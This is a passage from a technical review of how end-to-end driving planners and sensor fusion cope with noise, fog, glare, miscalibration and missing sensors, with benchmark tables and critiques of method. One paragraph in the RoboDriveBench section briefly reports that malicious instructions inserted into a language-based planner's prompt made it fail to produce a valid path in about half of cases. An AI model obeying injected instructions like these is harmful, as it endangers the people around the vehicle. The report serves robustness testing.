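| Noise 10 | Ordinary camera noise | 2.01 |
| Noise 30 | Moderate degradation | 2.07 |
| Noise 50 | Heavy sensor noise | 2.16 |
| Noise 70 | Severe low-light noise | 2.30 |
| Brightness × 0.4 | Tunnel entry, dusk | 2.06 |
| Brightness × 1.6 | Sun glare | 2.06 |
| Light fog | Visibility of about 500 m | 2.06 |
| Dense fog | Visibility of about 100 m | 2.09 |

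The heaviest noise raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 0.30 m, or 15%, and every other degradation raised it by less. The researchers found no statistically significant effect from the mildest noise or the darkened images.

Most of these increases are also small compared with the variation between runs. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj reran all the conditions for another experiment, the ADE at noise level 30 was 1.97 m instead of 2.07 m, slightly better than the 2.01 m for clean images in the same run. This 0.10 m difference between runs is larger than six of the eight increases in the table. Only the increase under the heaviest noise is well above 0.10 m, and it was 0.22 m in the second run.

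Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the results at four noise levels, with ADE rising about 0.05 m for every 10 units of noise, and suggest that developers use it for risk assessment. The line fits reasonably well within the tested range. But ADE rises by 0.06 m, then 0.09 m, then 0.14 m over three equal steps, so the harm may be accelerating, and a developer who extended the line beyond a noise level of 70 could underestimate it. The researchers acknowledge that four points are a weak basis for the formula.

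Many small errors and a few large ones can also produce the same average. The ADE would rise by 0.30 m if every plan were 0.30 m worse, or if one plan in 100 were 30 m worse and the rest were unchanged. The breakdown by scene type partly shows how the increase was distributed. ADE rose most for stop signals (up to 0.36 m) and for following another vehicle (up to 0.34 m), and by only 0.14 m for passing manoeuvres under heavy noise. Vehicle-following scenes had the lowest ADE of any type on clean images, 1.75 m. In both of the worst-affected types, the right speed depends on seeing one particular thing, the signal or the vehicle ahead. That makes these increases more worrying than the average, although they are still modest for a 6.4-second plan.

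The ego-status shortcut may also hide some of the damage here. The researchers suggest that the car's recent motion, which Alpamayo R1 receives along with the images, keeps its path stable when the images go dark. They compared the planner with the constant-speed baseline, but didn't test it on blank images or compare it with a trained network that receives only the car's motion. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 2.00 m on clean images comes from what the planner saw and how much from what it extrapolated.

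In the repeated runs, the researchers also cut off the planner's explanation after a single token, so that it planned without one. This raised the ADE by 0.30 m on clean images, as much as the heaviest noise did in the main experiment, and by 0.20 to 0.37 m on damaged ones. Writing the explanation may help the planner, or a network trained always to write one may plan badly when it is interrupted. The researchers say that further controls would be needed to separate the two.

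### Cleaning up the images first

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that smoothing the noise out of images before the planner receives them had no statistically significant effect on its plans, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They tried six standard treatments: a bilateral filter, two sizes of Gaussian blur, two sizes of median filter and JPEG compression. For each, they measured how far the damaged-image plan lay from the clean-image plan. The best treatment, the bilateral filter, reduced this deviation by 0.7 m from a starting point of 21 to 24 m.

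The treatments cut the deviation by 9.8 m in scenes where it had been above 30 m, but increased it by 7.9 m in scenes where it had been below 10 m. Because mild degradation is far more common, the researchers conclude that a vehicle shouldn't filter every image, and suggest filtering only when the damage is severe.

That advice may rest on regression to the mean. If part of each deviation is random, the scenes with the largest deviations will mostly show smaller ones when measured again, and those with the smallest will mostly show larger ones. This would produce the same split even if the filter did nothing. Repeating the measurement without a filter would show how much of the effect is real.

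### When the explanation changes

Priyadershi and Frtunikj's main finding is that Alpamayo R1's planned path changes much more on damaged images when the short explanation it writes with each plan also changes. The explanation differed from the one for the clean image in about a third of the 15,968 tests on damaged images. In those tests, the path deviated from the clean-image path by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. In one example, the planner lost track of the vehicle ahead, as in the case described earlier. The explanations sounded equally confident whether or not they had changed.

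A deviation of 21.8 m sounds like a car on the wrong side of a motorway. It can't be the typical distance between the two paths, though. Under the heaviest noise, the clean-image plans were on average 2.00 m from the human's path and the damaged-image plans 2.30 m. The two sets of plans can therefore be at most 4.30 m apart per waypoint on average, while the deviations in the study average about 10 m over all conditions. The figure is a norm over the whole path of 64 waypoints:

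$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert \hat{p}_t^{\,\text{clean}}-\hat{p}_t^{\,\text{damaged}}\rVert^2}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives a root-mean-square distance per waypoint of about 2.7 m when the explanation changed and 0.5 m when it didn't. The ratio is still fivefold, but the distances are much smaller.

The study counts a deviation of more than 5 m as unsafe, which the same correction reduces to 0.63 m per waypoint. A damaged-image plan would count as unsafe if it were just 0.6 km/h faster or slower than the clean-image plan throughout, and a constant difference of 2.6 km/h would produce the 21.8 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a 5 m deviation as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds", which doesn't fit their formula. The clean-image plan also isn't necessarily the right one. Darkening the images made 51.7% of plans deviate by more than 5 m but raised the ADE by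 only 0.06 m, so the new plans were on average about as close to the human's path as the old ones.

Chance may account for some of the link between explanation and path. Alpamayo R1 picks each word of its explanation partly at random, and its path starts from random noise. The researchers reset the random seed before every run and argue that sampling variation therefore doesn't affect the comparison. But a fixed seed only repeats the same random draws, and even with the same draws, a tiny change in the image can change one word, after which the explanation continues differently. If the explanation has a different length and the software takes all its random numbers from one sequence, the path also starts from different noise. Explanation and path would then change together even if the planner perceived the scene equally well both times.

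Running the same clean image with two different seeds would show how often the explanation and the path change without any degradation. The study reports no such comparison. Noise at level 10, its mildest condition, had no measurable effect on the ADE but still changed 18.1% of explanations and pushed 18.8% of paths over the 5 m threshold. At least some of these changes probably reflect how sensitive the sampling is rather than a loss of information about the road.

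The researchers also tested whether a changed explanation could serve as an alarm for deviations above 5 m. In the table, recall is the share of these deviations that came with a changed explanation, and the false-positive rate is the share of smaller deviations that did.

| Damage | Explanations changed (%) | Deviations above 5 m (%) | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
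| Noise 10 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 78.7 | 4.1 |
| Noise 30 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 60.1 | 11.3 |
| Noise 50 | 45.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 18.9 |
| Noise 70 | 52.7 | 70.6 | 63.3 | 27.1 |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 39.0 | 51.7 | 63.5 | 12.8 |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 72.8 | 10.2 |
| Light fog | 16.9 | 18.1 | 76.5 | 3.7 |
| Dense fog | 33.8 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 10.2 |

The alarm works better on lightly degraded images than on heavily degraded ones. In light fog, it catches about three-quarters of the large deviations and rarely goes off without one. In dense fog, it misses 40% of them, and under the heaviest noise it misses 37% and goes off in 27% of the cases with a small deviation. The researchers suspect that when images are very poor, the language part of the model defaults to phrases common in its training data, so the explanation stays fluent and unchanged while the path drifts.

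Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and deviation, but this is calculated from the averages for eight kinds of damage. For individual plans, the correlation is 0.53, which corresponds to a little over a quarter of the variation. The alarm also needs a clean image of the same moment for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. They state clearly that they haven't built a monitor for use on the road.

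### RoboDriveBench

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared several planners on RoboDriveBench, a benchmark of nuScenes recordings degraded in 11 ways. Six of these imitate sensing problems: darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, each at three levels of severity. Darkness degrades only the images, because it doesn't affect lidar. The other five degrade both the images and the lidar data. The table gives each planner's result on clean data and its worst average among the six.

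| Planner | Path error, clean (m) | Path error, worst (m) | Collisions, clean (%) | Collisions, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 1.18 (blur) | 0.13 | 1.18 (blur) |
| VAD | 0.72 | 1.11 (snow) | 0.22 | 0.89 (snow) |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.86 (snow) | 0.29 | 0.50 (darkness) |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.10 (snow) | 0.58 | 0.58 (snow) |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.65 (darkness) | 0.18 | 0.31 (darkness) |
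| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 | 0.57 (darkness) | 0.14 | 0.25 (darkness) |

These effects are much larger than those on Alpamayo R1. UniAD's collision rate rose ninefold under motion blur. VAD's path error rose by 0.39 m in simulated snow, compared with 0.08 m in Li and colleagues' test. The two studies may have simulated different amounts of snow, but they probably also used different versions of VAD. The larger rise was from a clean error of 0.72 m, which matches the version without ego status in its planning module. That version would be unable to plan from ego status when the images degrade.

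The evidence is mixed for Liao and colleagues' conclusion that planners built on language models (the last four rows) withstand sensor damage better than UniAD and VAD. Their main measure divides the collision rate on damaged data by the rate on clean data, which makes a planner look fragile if its clean rate is very low. OpenEMMA looks almost perfectly robust by this measure because its clean collision rate was the highest of all. In simulated fog, UniAD and OpenEMMA had nearly the same collision rate, 0.56% and 0.57%, and in darkness UniAD's was clearly lower.

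The language-based planners also received different input. The study used its own versions of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, built from the original papers. DriveVLM received the car's path over the last two seconds, and OpenEMMA received the car's speed and curvature over the last five. Image damage doesn't affect this motion history, which may explain much of their stability, just as ego status did for VAD.

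Adding lidar and radar to RoboDriveVLM helped in every condition, but relative to clean data it helped least in darkness, even though the lidar data were intact. With all sensors, the planner's path error rose from 0.39 m on clean data to 0.57 m in darkness, but only to 0.41 m in fog, which degraded both camera and lidar data. An intact sensor is evidently not enough if the planner continues to rely on a degraded one.

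The other five kinds of damage affected the text prompt containing a language-based planner's instructions. Some did more harm than any weather. Character errors in the prompt raised DriveVLM's path error from 0.69 m to 1.83 m, and missing words raised RoboDriveVLM's from 0.39 m to 1.35 m. When the researchers inserted malicious instructions, RoboDriveVLM failed to produce a valid path in about half of all cases. Planners that write their path as text can therefore fail to produce one at all, unlike those that calculate coordinates directly. The usual path error doesn't count these failures, so Liao and colleagues multiply it by a penalty for the share of invalid outputs.

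### Miscalibration and stale frames

These experiments mostly test weather and noise, but a knocked camera or a late frame can do as much harm. Guo, Yang and colleagues tested both problems on nuScenes with their planner, FlowAD, and with SparseDrive, the planner it builds on. They added noise to the images, multiplied the calibration and position parameters by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05, and randomly replaced the current frame with one up to two frames old, or up to about a second at the usual nuScenes frame spacing.

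Calibration errors degraded planning more than noise or stale frames did. They raised SparseDrive's path error from 0.58 m to 0.65 m and its collision rate from 0.06% to 0.08%, while noise raised the path error only to 0.60 m. FlowAD's path error rose from 0.52 m to 0.53 m with noise or stale frames, 0.56 m with calibration errors, and 0.57 m with all three together.

The same experiment also found that degraded input slows the response to a new driving command, such as "turn left". It measured the delay as the number of frames before the planned position three seconds ahead comes within half a metre of the human's. For SparseDrive, calibration errors raised this delay from 2.30 to 3.22 frames. For FlowAD, all three faults together raised it from 0.91 to 2.17 frames, an increase of more than half a second. Path error largely misses this delay because it averages over all moments, and in most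 of them the car just continues as before.

The effect of stale frames is surprisingly small, considering that a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 m in a second. Because frames were chosen at random, many were up to date, and the late ones came from a smooth recording in which little changes from one second to the next. Staleness matters most in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out, which are rare in such data. The calibration test is also limited because it multiplied parameters by a random factor rather than turning one camera by a degree and leaving it there, so its results don't translate directly into a mounting tolerance.

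### Questions about damaged images

Some benchmarks test what a model understands without asking it for a path. DriveBench asks vision-language models questions about perception, prediction and planning, using artificially degraded driving images. According to *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026), DriveBench revealed severe hallucinations, in which models described things the images did not support. The paper covers a 2025 competition in which one of the five tracks built on DriveBench.

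In the second phase of that track, the winning team scored 60.4% overall, with 100% on "corruption" questions but only about 50% on each of the two kinds of planning question. The runner-up scored 99% on corruption and between 53% and 64% on planning. If the corruption questions test whether a model recognises the damage, as the name suggests, then a model can identify a foggy image perfectly and still do poorly on planning questions.

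These scores are hard to connect to driving. A model may correctly answer that the car should slow down but plan a path that continues at full speed, or give the wrong answer but plan a path that slows down. For planners like Alpamayo R1, which produce both an answer and a path, such questions can help engineers find out which part of the scene the model has missed, but not whether the car would have stopped.

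### What synthetic, open-loop and closed-loop tests can show

Synthetic damage is useful because the researcher can run the same scene with and without it, so any difference comes from the damage or from the planner's own randomness. This is rarely possible with real bad weather. When Zhang and colleagues compared day and night driving, the scenes differed in more than lighting. But synthetic damage is usually simpler than real damage. Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied it to each frame independently and to all cameras at once, while a smear of mud stays in the same place on one lens for an hour. A planner might average out noise that changes from frame to frame, but it can't do this with mud.

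Synthetic fog also leaves the human driver's path unchanged, because the person was driving in clear weather. An open-loop test therefore counts sensible slowing in fog as error. If a planner's path was 10 km/h slower than the human's, the speed difference alone would give it an ADE of about 9 m over 6.4 seconds, worse than the 6.32 m of the constant-speed baseline, which uses no visual input. Alpamayo R1's ADE in simulated dense fog was 2.09 m, so on average it can't have slowed down by anywhere near 10 km/h.

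Open-loop tests still show what a planner is sensitive to, and they need little enough compute to cover thousands of scenes and many kinds of input damage. A large change, like UniAD's ninefold rise in collisions, is worth investigating. A small change is much less informative, because the planner may be relying on ego status for its path, and because an average over ordinary traffic is a poor measure of performance in the rare moments when the cameras matter most. Searching for the worst plausible error, as Hanselmann and colleagues did, comes closer to testing those moments.

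Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car recovers from a bad plan or makes its situation worse. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly, which makes almost no difference over four seconds. Over a whole route, however, it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Degraded input could set off a similar chain of problems. In the corruption experiments in this section, the car never followed the planned path. Tao and colleagues did run closed-loop tests with damaged images, which the section on the scene model covers.

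Closed-loop scores are noisy, however. According to Wang and colleagues, the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs in CARLA, and most published scores come from a single run. If that figure is a standard deviation, researchers would need about eight runs with clean images and eight with fog for a 5-point drop to equal two standard errors. The simulator's images also differ from real ones, so a planner may fail in simulated fog because of that difference rather than the fog.

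Researchers could avoid much of this closed-loop testing if open-loop results reliably predicted closed-loop ones for the same planner. Waymo research cited by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to hope they do, since open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of planners received more data and computing power. But that research varied the training, not the condition of the sensors. A planner that relies on the car's speed rather than its view of the road would keep a low open-loop error in fog, even if it would crash when actually driving.

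## What can be done at the sensors themselves?

Engineers can stop some degraded input before it reaches the scene model by combining sensors that fail in different conditions, keeping the sensors clean and aligned, and repairing damaged images in software. How much this helps depends on the physics of each type of sensor. The table includes thermal cameras, which form images from heat radiation. Some developers add them for night driving.

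| Sensor | Fog | Rain and snow | Glare | Darkness | Dirt, water or ice on the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Loses contrast with distance | Drops and flakes blur or hide details | Bright areas wash out | Needs headlights or street lights | Blurs or hides part of the image |
| Lidar | Range collapses, droplets create false points | Range shrinks, flakes create false points | Mostly unaffected unless the sun is close to the target | Unaffected | Blocks or weakens part of the scan |
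| Radar | Little loss in the air | Heavy rain weakens the signal | Unaffected | Unaffected | A film of water weakens the signal |
| Thermal camera | Loses contrast in very dense fog | Wet surfaces differ less in temperature | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected | Ice or condensation blocks the heat radiation |

### Fog

Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Contrast falls with distance $d$ as $e^{-kd}$, where $k$ measures the density of the fog, so the visibility is about $3/k$. Lidar light travels through the fog twice, out and back, so fog scales the echo from range $R$ by $e^{-2kR}$. The echo therefore falls to 5% of its clear-air strength at half the visibility. In the densest fog of *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset, the visibility is 50 m, so the lidar echo falls to 5% at 25 m.

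Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars in a fog chamber. With visibility below 40 m, the lidars lost targets at distances well under 25 m, even a target that reflects 90% of the light. Droplets close to the car also reflected light, creating false points around the sensor. More laser power extended the range, but lidars already work near the limit for eye safety, and high power can overload the detector in clear air.

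Those lidars are now old, but a recent test also found short ranges. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, calculated a lidar range of 17 to 19 m in heavy fog from how quickly the fog's own echoes faded with distance. The calculation uses a constant of 3.912, which Lee attributes to a 5% contrast threshold but which corresponds to a 2% threshold. Using the constant for 5% would give a range of about 14 m. Either range is too short for a car at 50 km/h, which needs about 23 m to stop with the delay and braking assumed earlier.

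Thermal cameras did better in a chamber run by the same French institute. Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, placed a pedestrian 10 to 25 m away. With narrow lenses, standard detection software found the pedestrian in at least 90% of images once visibility reached 13 or 14 m. Detecting a parked electric car, which was barely warmer than its surroundings, at the same rate required visibility of 21 to 31 m. With a wide 90° lens, the detection rate never reached 90% for either. The camera's manufacturer co-wrote the study. The tests stopped at 25 m, so they don't show what a thermal camera can do at motorway speeds.

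Fog itself weakens radar only slightly. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, tested a radar and a lidar with a pedestrian dummy up to 44 m away, in visibility as low as 6 m, and found that fog affected the lidar far more. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data clean for a similar reason. But on a foggy morning at an outdoor test site, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, saw the radar signal decline for hours while visibility stayed steadily low. They attribute this to water building up on the sensor and the targets, an effect missing from datasets with clean radar.

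### Rain, snow and wet windows

Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, where Smith and colleagues work, ran the site for two years with fixed targets up to 250 m away. In a downpour of more than 100 mm/h, with some hail, the radar echo from a target at 175 m fell by 20 decibels, to 1% of its usual power. Weihmayr and colleagues also found that rain weakened radar slightly more than lidar, in relative terms. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that lidar loses 30% of its recognition distance and 45% of its valid points in rain of 45 mm/h.

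However, judging a lidar's condition by counting points can mislead. At the British site, echoes from a target grew weaker in rain and fog, but the number of points on it rose, probably because its wet surface scattered more light.

Water on the window affected the camera as much as water in the air. During light rain of less than 7 mm/h, droplets on the camera housing at times reduced sharpness more than much heavier rain had earlier that day. All three types of sensor took time to recover after the downpour, and Smith and colleagues think that windows and targets were still wet. A car's sensors can therefore stay degraded after the rain has stopped.

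Snow causes false lidar detections and builds up on the sensors. Waymo (2026) reports that new software improves its radar's performance in rain and snow, but gives no detection ranges.

### Glare and darkness

A conventional camera can record a brightness range of about 60 decibels (Viktor and Kiss, 2026, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*), meaning the brightest usable level is about 1,000 times the darkest. A scene with a low sun and a pedestrian in shadow can exceed that range. Event cameras reach 120 to 140 decibels, or at least a million to one, but their pixels report only changes in brightness, not absolute levels.

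Lidar and radar work in the dark because they supply their own illumination, but adding one of them doesn't guarantee that a car will brake. All About Industries' *Driver assistance systems recognize pedestrians at night* reports that emergency braking systems with radar and an ordinary camera failed several night tests, while systems that also had a thermal camera passed them all. This may be because many such systems need a camera to confirm that a radar echo comes from a pedestrian.

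### Why a second sensor may help less than expected

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a pedestrian in 1% of the moments that matter. If their failures are independent, both miss her in 0.01 × 0.01 of those moments, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, such as slush thrown over the whole front of the car. The shared cause disables both sensors in 0.1% of moments, and each also fails for reasons of its own in about 0.9%. The chance of losing both is then

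$$0.001+0.999\times 0.009^2\approx 0.00108$$

or about 1 in 925. Each sensor is as reliable as before, but double failures are almost 11 times as common. A third sensor behind the same slush hardly helps, since all three would still fail in about 1 moment in 1,000. A third sensor on the roof, out of reach of the slush and with its own 1% failure rate, would reduce this to about 1 in 92,500.

Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, and wet sensor windows can affect every type of sensor. A shared power supply, clock or mounting bracket can also make sensors that use different physics fail together. Designers therefore look for combinations of sensors that share few weaknesses. For example, *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes a system that estimates distance in smoke using radar and a thermal camera, because smoke affects both lidar and ordinary cameras.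 The calculation also assumes that fusion uses whichever sensor still works, an assumption the next section examines.

### Keeping sensors clean, synchronised and aligned

Overlapping fields of view let one sensor cover for another. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping coverage up to 500 m away. The company has since said that the previous generation had more than twice as many cameras. With fewer cameras, each has to cover a larger area, so one dirty lens could block more of the view unless another sensor covers the same area.

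Wipers, washer nozzles and air jets remove dirt and droplets, and heaters melt ice. Waymo (2025) describes an automated cleaning system with heating elements that lets its vehicles continue without pulling over. Smith and colleagues also mention water-repellent coatings, but warn that these measures may wear the surface over time. None of them helps with fog or dust in the air. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA similarly distinguishes between conditions a vehicle can clear with wipers, headlights or exposure compensation and those it can't.

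A long exposure collects more light at night but blurs moving objects. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s, for example, moves 10 cm during a 20-millisecond exposure. Many cameras combine a long exposure with a short one. Automatic exposure can also produce a poor image. As one fog cleared after sunrise, the camera on the British site overexposed the white parts of its target.

Separate power supplies and data cables keep one blown fuse or cut wire from disabling the camera and radar together. Time synchronisation gives all sensors a common clock, so each reading carries the time it was taken. Software can use these times to estimate a tracked car's current position, but it can't detect a pedestrian who stepped out after the last frame.

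Online recalibration corrects the assumed position of a sensor during driving. For a camera and a lidar, software finds features that appear in both, such as the edges of a lamp post, and looks for the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that line them up best:

$$\min_{R,\,t}\ \sum_i \lVert u_i-\pi(RX_i+t)\rVert^2$$

Here $X_i$ is a feature's position in the lidar data, $u_i$ is its position in the image, and $\pi$ is the calculation that projects a point in space onto the image. An empty or foggy road has few such features. The method also finds only misalignment between the two sensors. If a knock turns a bracket that holds both, they stay aligned with each other but point in the wrong direction. Detecting this requires a third reference, such as the car's actual direction of motion.

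### Image restoration

Restoration software tries to undo damage after the camera has recorded it. For fog, it can start from Koschmieder's law, which *Visibility Restoration in Infra-Red Images* (2020) gives as

$$I=I_0\,e^{-kd}+I_S\,(1-e^{-kd})$$

where $I$ is the recorded brightness, $I_0$ the brightness without fog and $I_S$ the brightness of the sky. Solving for $I_0$ removes the haze:

$$I_0=I_S+(I-I_S)\,e^{kd}$$

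The factor $e^{kd}$ amplifies noise as well as contrast, and at the visibility distance it equals 20. Suppose a car is 100 brightness levels darker than the sky in clear air, and the camera's noise is 2 levels. At that distance, fog reduces the difference to 5 levels. Restoration brings it back to 100 but raises the noise to 40, so the car is no easier to distinguish from the noise. The formula also requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which is hard to measure in fog.

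A neural network can produce a smoother result because it learns from examples what clear images usually look like. But a hidden patch of road most likely contains more road, so the network may fill in an empty lane where a pedestrian is standing. It may also remove the haze that might have made the planner slow down. Smith and colleagues give the example of rain that cuts a camera's range from 100 m to 20 m. If the vehicle doesn't account for the shorter range, it may treat the road beyond 20 m as empty. Similarly, Lee points out that a lidar point cloud with its fog points removed doesn't show how far the sensor can still detect anything.

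Image restoration can recover real information when other frames contain it. Raindrops in the air move between frames, so software can often fill in the background behind them from an earlier frame. Restoration may also help a detector trained only on clear images, even if it adds no information. It should be judged by whether it improves the plan. The standard filters tried on Alpamayo R1 had no significant effect on its plans.

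### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began moving from cameras plus radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be the way to a general solution. In another statement, reported by Electrek (2025), he claimed that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", meaning that sensors can disagree.

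Disagreement between sensors is a problem. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of real obstacles and each report a phantom obstacle in 1% of moments, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, misses fall to 0.01% but phantoms rise to about 2%. If it brakes only when both report one, phantoms fall to 0.01% but misses rise to about 2%. Neither rule beats the camera alone on both counts. Older car radars made this worse because they measured height poorly, so a bridge over the road could look like a stopped vehicle.

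A fusion network can do better than either rule by learning to rely on radar more in fog and less near bridges. It could even learn to ignore the radar, so in principle adding a sensor shouldn't make a well-trained system worse. In practice it might, because a network can fall far short of learning when to rely on each sensor. RoboDriveVLM, for example, performed much worse in darkness even though its lidar was intact.

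Tesla's second argument is that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. According to NHTSA, the company said this in an April 2025 earnings call. *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026), from the enthusiast site Tesla North, explains that the network receives raw light measurements instead of a finished picture, in which processing has turned bright areas solid white. This can plausibly help, because raw data preserve differences that ordinary processing discards.

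Photon counting can't remove all the effects of glare, though. Photon counts vary randomly by about the square root of their size. If a pedestrian's coat sends 1,200 photons to a pixel and the background sends 1,000, the difference of 200 is about six times the random variation of 32. If sunlight scattered in the lens adds 9,000 photons to both, the variation rises to about 100, and the difference is only about twice the variation. With still more light, the pixel saturates and records no difference. Photon counting also can't restore contrast that fog has removed.

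Waymo argues that safe AI needs "equally resilient inputs" and that lidar and radar provide redundancy when a camera's view is limited. It also advertises that its cameras can record shadow details in the glare of high beams, so Waymo and Tesla are both trying to solve the glare problem at the camera. In fog, the physics supports Waymo's argument, but mostly because of radar. Jalopnik claims that the conditions causing Tesla's problems have little effect on radar or lidar, but this is wrong for lidar in fog.

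A good way to settle the dispute would be to train the same system with and without radar and lidar, test both versions against the same fog, glare and bridges, and count missed obstacles and needless braking. This would be better than comparing crash rates, because Tesla's system has a human supervisor and Waymo's drives alone within limited service areas. Tesla may already have some relevant data. NHTSA, which is investigating low-visibility crashes, has asked the company for tests from before and after the 2021 change, detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have helped in each crash. It has also requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

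If removing radar reduced needless braking without shortening detection distances in fog, that would support Musk's claim. A large drop in detection distance in fog would count against it, especially if radar could have detected the vehicles that Tesla's system missed before the crashes. Waymo could help by publishing its detection distances in fog and how often its sensors disagree.

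## How can the scene model stay usable when a sensor is damaged or missing?

A second sensor makes a car safer only if the fusion step relies on it at the right moment. Suppose mud covers a third of the front camera's lens while the lidar works perfectly. An ordinary fusion network may still build a poor scene model from the partial image and complete lidar scan, because its calculation doesn't represent the condition of the sensors.

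### Why ordinary fusion spreads damage

Many fusion networks use attention, a calculation that sets how much each piece of one sensor's data contributes to each part of the scene model. For a given cell of the lidar grid, the network computes a list of numbers $q$ from the lidar data. For each region $j$ of the camera image, it computes a list $k_j$ from the image. The weight of region $j$ is then

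$$w_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. Both lists describe what the data look like, and neither describes whether the sensor is healthy. A patch of glare also produces numbers, and they may happen to resemble those of a white van. If two image regions match a lidar cell equally well, each gets half the weight. If glare then raises the exponent of one of them by 2, its share rises to 88%.

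Damage in one part of the sensor input also spreads to other features. TransFuser, an end-to-end planner often used as a baseline, applies attention between camera and lidar at several resolutions, so each later cell mixes many earlier ones. Tao and colleagues describe the result as local corruption smeared through the attention map. By the time the features reach the planner, engineers can no longer remove the corrupted part.

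In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, a summary of his own research, Mohan (2026) identifies a recurring failure in which fusing data from a corrupted sensor can give a worse result than using one robust sensor alone. He reports that sensor failures and calibration drift lower the panoptic quality of leading camera-lidar systems by 5 to 16 points. Panoptic quality is a score out of 100 for labelling a scene and separating its objects.

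Researchers have tried four remedies: hiding sensors during training, filling in missing data, weighting data by its estimated reliability, and falling back on stored images of the road. Most of their tests measure detection rather than driving. A single missed object in the car's lane can be fatal, but the PDM-Closed experiment showed that many missed objects have no effect on the plan, so a better detection score doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

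### Hiding sensors during training

Modality dropout removes whole sensors at random while the network trains. If $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are the inputs from $K$ sensors, training minimises the average loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[L\big(f_\theta(m_1x_1,\dots,m_Kx_K),\,a\big)\big]$$

where each $m_k$ is randomly 0 (hidden) or 1 (present), and $a$ is the correct answer. A network that leans entirely on lidar does badly whenever the lidar is hidden, so training pushes it to get what it can from the cameras as well.

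*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) used a dropout rate of 15% for a camera-lidar detector and then switched off each type of sensor completely. The table shows the paper's percentages converted to nuScenes scores. Mean average precision (mAP) rises when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones, and the nuScenes detection score (NDS) also counts errors in position, size, heading and speed. Both run from 0 to 100.

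| Working sensors | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Lidar only | 63.8 | 68.5 |
| Cameras only | 50.4 | 62.1 |

These scores are good for a detector that has lost one of its two sensor types. In the same paper, the lidar-only detector CenterPoint scores 59.3 mAP and the camera-only BEVFormer scores 41.7. Narayanan and colleagues credit modality dropout for these results, but they don't report a version trained without it, so the rest of the design may also have contributed.

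A network probably learns to handle only the sensor losses it encounters in training. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) tested two other detectors with one type of sensor permanently absent. UniBEV, which was designed for missing sensors, scored 64.2 mAP with all sensors working, 58.2 with lidar alone and 35.0 with cameras alone. CMT scored 70.1, 60.0 and 0.3 in the same conditions. According to the paper, CMT was trained with camera input randomly hidden. The paper doesn't mention hiding lidar input during training, and CMT detected almost nothing without lidar. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

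Training with absent sensors may also prepare a model poorly for damaged ones. When Narayanan and colleagues removed only part of the lidar's field of view, MambaFusion's mAP fell to 46.0, lower than the 50.4 it kept with no lidar. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the small gap may not mean much, but one would expect partial lidar data to be clearly better than none. A plausible explanation is that the network compensates for a missing scan but processes a half-empty one as a normal scan of an empty street. MambaFusion was also weak in snow, which degrades both sensors. It scored 65.2, behind the 67.1 of RoboFusion, an older detector that it beat in most other conditions.

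A misaligned sensor needs different treatment because its data are intact but don't line up with data from the other sensors. MambaFusion has a module that estimates the shift between camera and lidar features and corrects it. When the researchers turned the cameras by 1° and moved them by 10 cm, the NDS fell by 3.2 points with this module and by 5.3 without it.

### Switching sensors off on a real robot

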